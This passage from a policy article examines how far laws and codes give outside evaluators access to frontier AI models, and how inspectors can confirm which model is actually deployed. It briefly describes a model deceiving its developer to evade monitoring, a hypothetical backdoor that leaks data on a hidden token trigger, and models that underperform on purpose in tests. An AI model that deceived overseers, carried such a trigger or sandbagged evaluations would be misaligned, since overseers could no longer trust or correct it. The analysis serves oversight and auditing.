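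Outsiders have a weaker right to inspect a model than the list suggests. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if it has shown that its model is as safe as an existing one, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The company also selects the evaluators, and being qualified doesn't entitle anyone to be chosen.

The word "adequate" causes trouble too. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code calls for appropriate access without specifying what that means in practice. It could mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. They propose an access level for each:

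- **Best practice** would be black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought, plus basic information about the model. This might suit a minor update.
- **The state of the art** would add a limited view of activations and output probabilities, and let evaluators train the model on their own data. This might suit a large jump in ability.
- **More innovative** access would be full white-box access with detailed information about training and internal tests. This might suit cases where the decision to release depends on the results.

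This is their own reading, which the Commission hasn't adopted. If it is right, a developer could meet the lowest standard without showing anyone the model's activations.

The time evaluators get is easier to check. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, an evaluator can run tests she already has but will struggle to build new ones around a model's activations, so a short deadline can make even extensive access almost useless.

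### What US states require

US states have relied more on reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state separate summaries about models they use internally.

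SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer can report such deception only after detecting it, so a company that never looks inside its models will have less to report. Each violation of the law carries a penalty of up to $1 million, far less than the EU's maximum for a large company.

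New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow SB 53 closely. However, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

| Rules | Reports | Outside audit or evaluation | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, if the Commission decides to evaluate | Yes, if the Commission requests it |
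| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | Yes, with exceptions | Activations and gradients are among the examples |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No, but developers must disclose the role of outside evaluators | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | No | No |

A law that requires audits doesn't necessarily give auditors access to the model either. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own safety framework by reading documents and interviewing staff, as accountants often do. The important clause in newer state legislation, such as California's 2026 auditing laws and Illinois's SB 315, is therefore the one that defines what an auditor may examine.

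### Why questions and answers may not be enough

Casper and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper that an auditor with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read outputs, can't give strong assurance. One reason is that a language model accepts far more inputs than anybody could try. Suppose somebody trained a model to leak data whenever a prompt contained a particular sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there would be 125 trillion possible sequences, and an auditor who tried a million of them at random would have about one chance in 125 million of finding the right one.

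White-box access can guide the search, though it doesn't remove this problem. Gradients can show which changes to a prompt would make the leak more likely, so the auditor can improve her guesses step by step. This works only if a partly correct sequence has some effect on the model, which a careful saboteur would try to prevent.

Even limited access can save a lot of testing. If a model gives a forbidden one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, an auditor who asks 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. With access to the output probabilities, she could see the 0.1% probability after asking once.

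Experiments since 2024 support part of the case for deeper access. Retraining worked best in the UK institute's game with underperforming models, so a law that let inspectors record activations but not train a copy of the model would rule out the most successful method. AuditBench suggested that access alone won't produce good audits, but inspectors can't try these methods without it. Apollo Research warned in May that without deeper access, governments may soon find it hard to verify developers' claims about loss of control.

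### Protecting the model and the test

Developers who grant access face risks besides the theft of their weights. Activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of a model, and researchers have used output probabilities alone to work out details of a commercial model's size. A version without safeguards could help its user carry out a cyberattack.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with precautions common in other industries. Evaluators can work in a secure room on the developer's premises, with an escort and an account that expires, or they can work through the developer's servers, as Casper and colleagues proposed. The developer can log everything they do.

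But that log can also reveal the evaluator's test questions. Bucknall and colleagues call this a problem of mutual privacy, because each side needs something the other wants to keep secret. Some proposed systems would make the evaluator submit her code to the developer for approval, which protects only the developer.

The EU regulation partly resolves this in the inspector's favour. The Commission may require a developer to disable logging of the Commission's access to the model, as far as the evaluation needs this. The developer would then have to trust the Commission's security, and Bucknall and colleagues warned in 2025 that badly designed rules could seriously compromise the security of models. Developers will have reason to object until the Commission shows that its test environments are hard to break into.

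Alternatively, a neutral intermediary could see both the model and the test and tell each side only what it needs to know. This needs no new technology, but both sides would have to agree on someone to trust.

Secrecy can also make an evaluator's tests less effective. After an early outside evaluation of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but think that giving evaluators fuller access and information could replace much of the developers' help. An inspector could also keep a few tests secret and discuss the rest with the developer.

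### Is it the same model?

All of these rights assume that the inspector examines the model that people actually use. Volkswagen sold cars whose software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, an AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the server that answers.

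The simplest safeguard is a version number that reveals nothing about the model's design. A developer could introduce this now, and it would prevent honest mix-ups, but it wouldn't stop a developer from putting the same number on two different models.

A cryptographic fingerprint is harder to fake. A standard program turns the file of weights into a short string of characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. An inspector could record the fingerprint of the model she tested and compare it with that of the model in use. But if the developer sends her the second fingerprint, she has to trust that it came from the model that answers customers' questions. The EU regulation would let the Commission ask for access to the hosting computers, where its inspectors could compute the fingerprint themselves.

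Inspectors would have to repeat the check, since developers update their models often. They would also have to record more than the weights, because the same weights can behave quite differently with another system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), different safety filters or different tools.

Without access to the servers, an inspector can send the same questions to the tested model and the public one and compare the answers. This would probably expose a crude substitution. But if the two models behaved differently on only one question in 10,000, a comparison of 1,000 randomly chosen questions would miss the difference about 90% of the time. Small variations between chips can also make identical models answer differently, so the inspector couldn't treat every mismatch as evidence of cheating.

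Researchers are working on stronger methods. One is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that an answer came from the weights with the recorded fingerprint while keeping the weights private. Another is the secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that can run a program out of reach of the computer's owner and certify which program ran.

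Neither is ready for routine inspections of the largest models. Charnock and colleagues write that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to use before anyone can deploy them reliably at scale. In an early demonstration of enclaves that Bucknall and colleagues describe, the evaluator could only run benchmarks, and the developer had to reveal the model's architecture to her. An inspector who wanted to record activations or retrain the model would need much more access. For now, she would have to go to the servers or trust what the developer says about which model they run.
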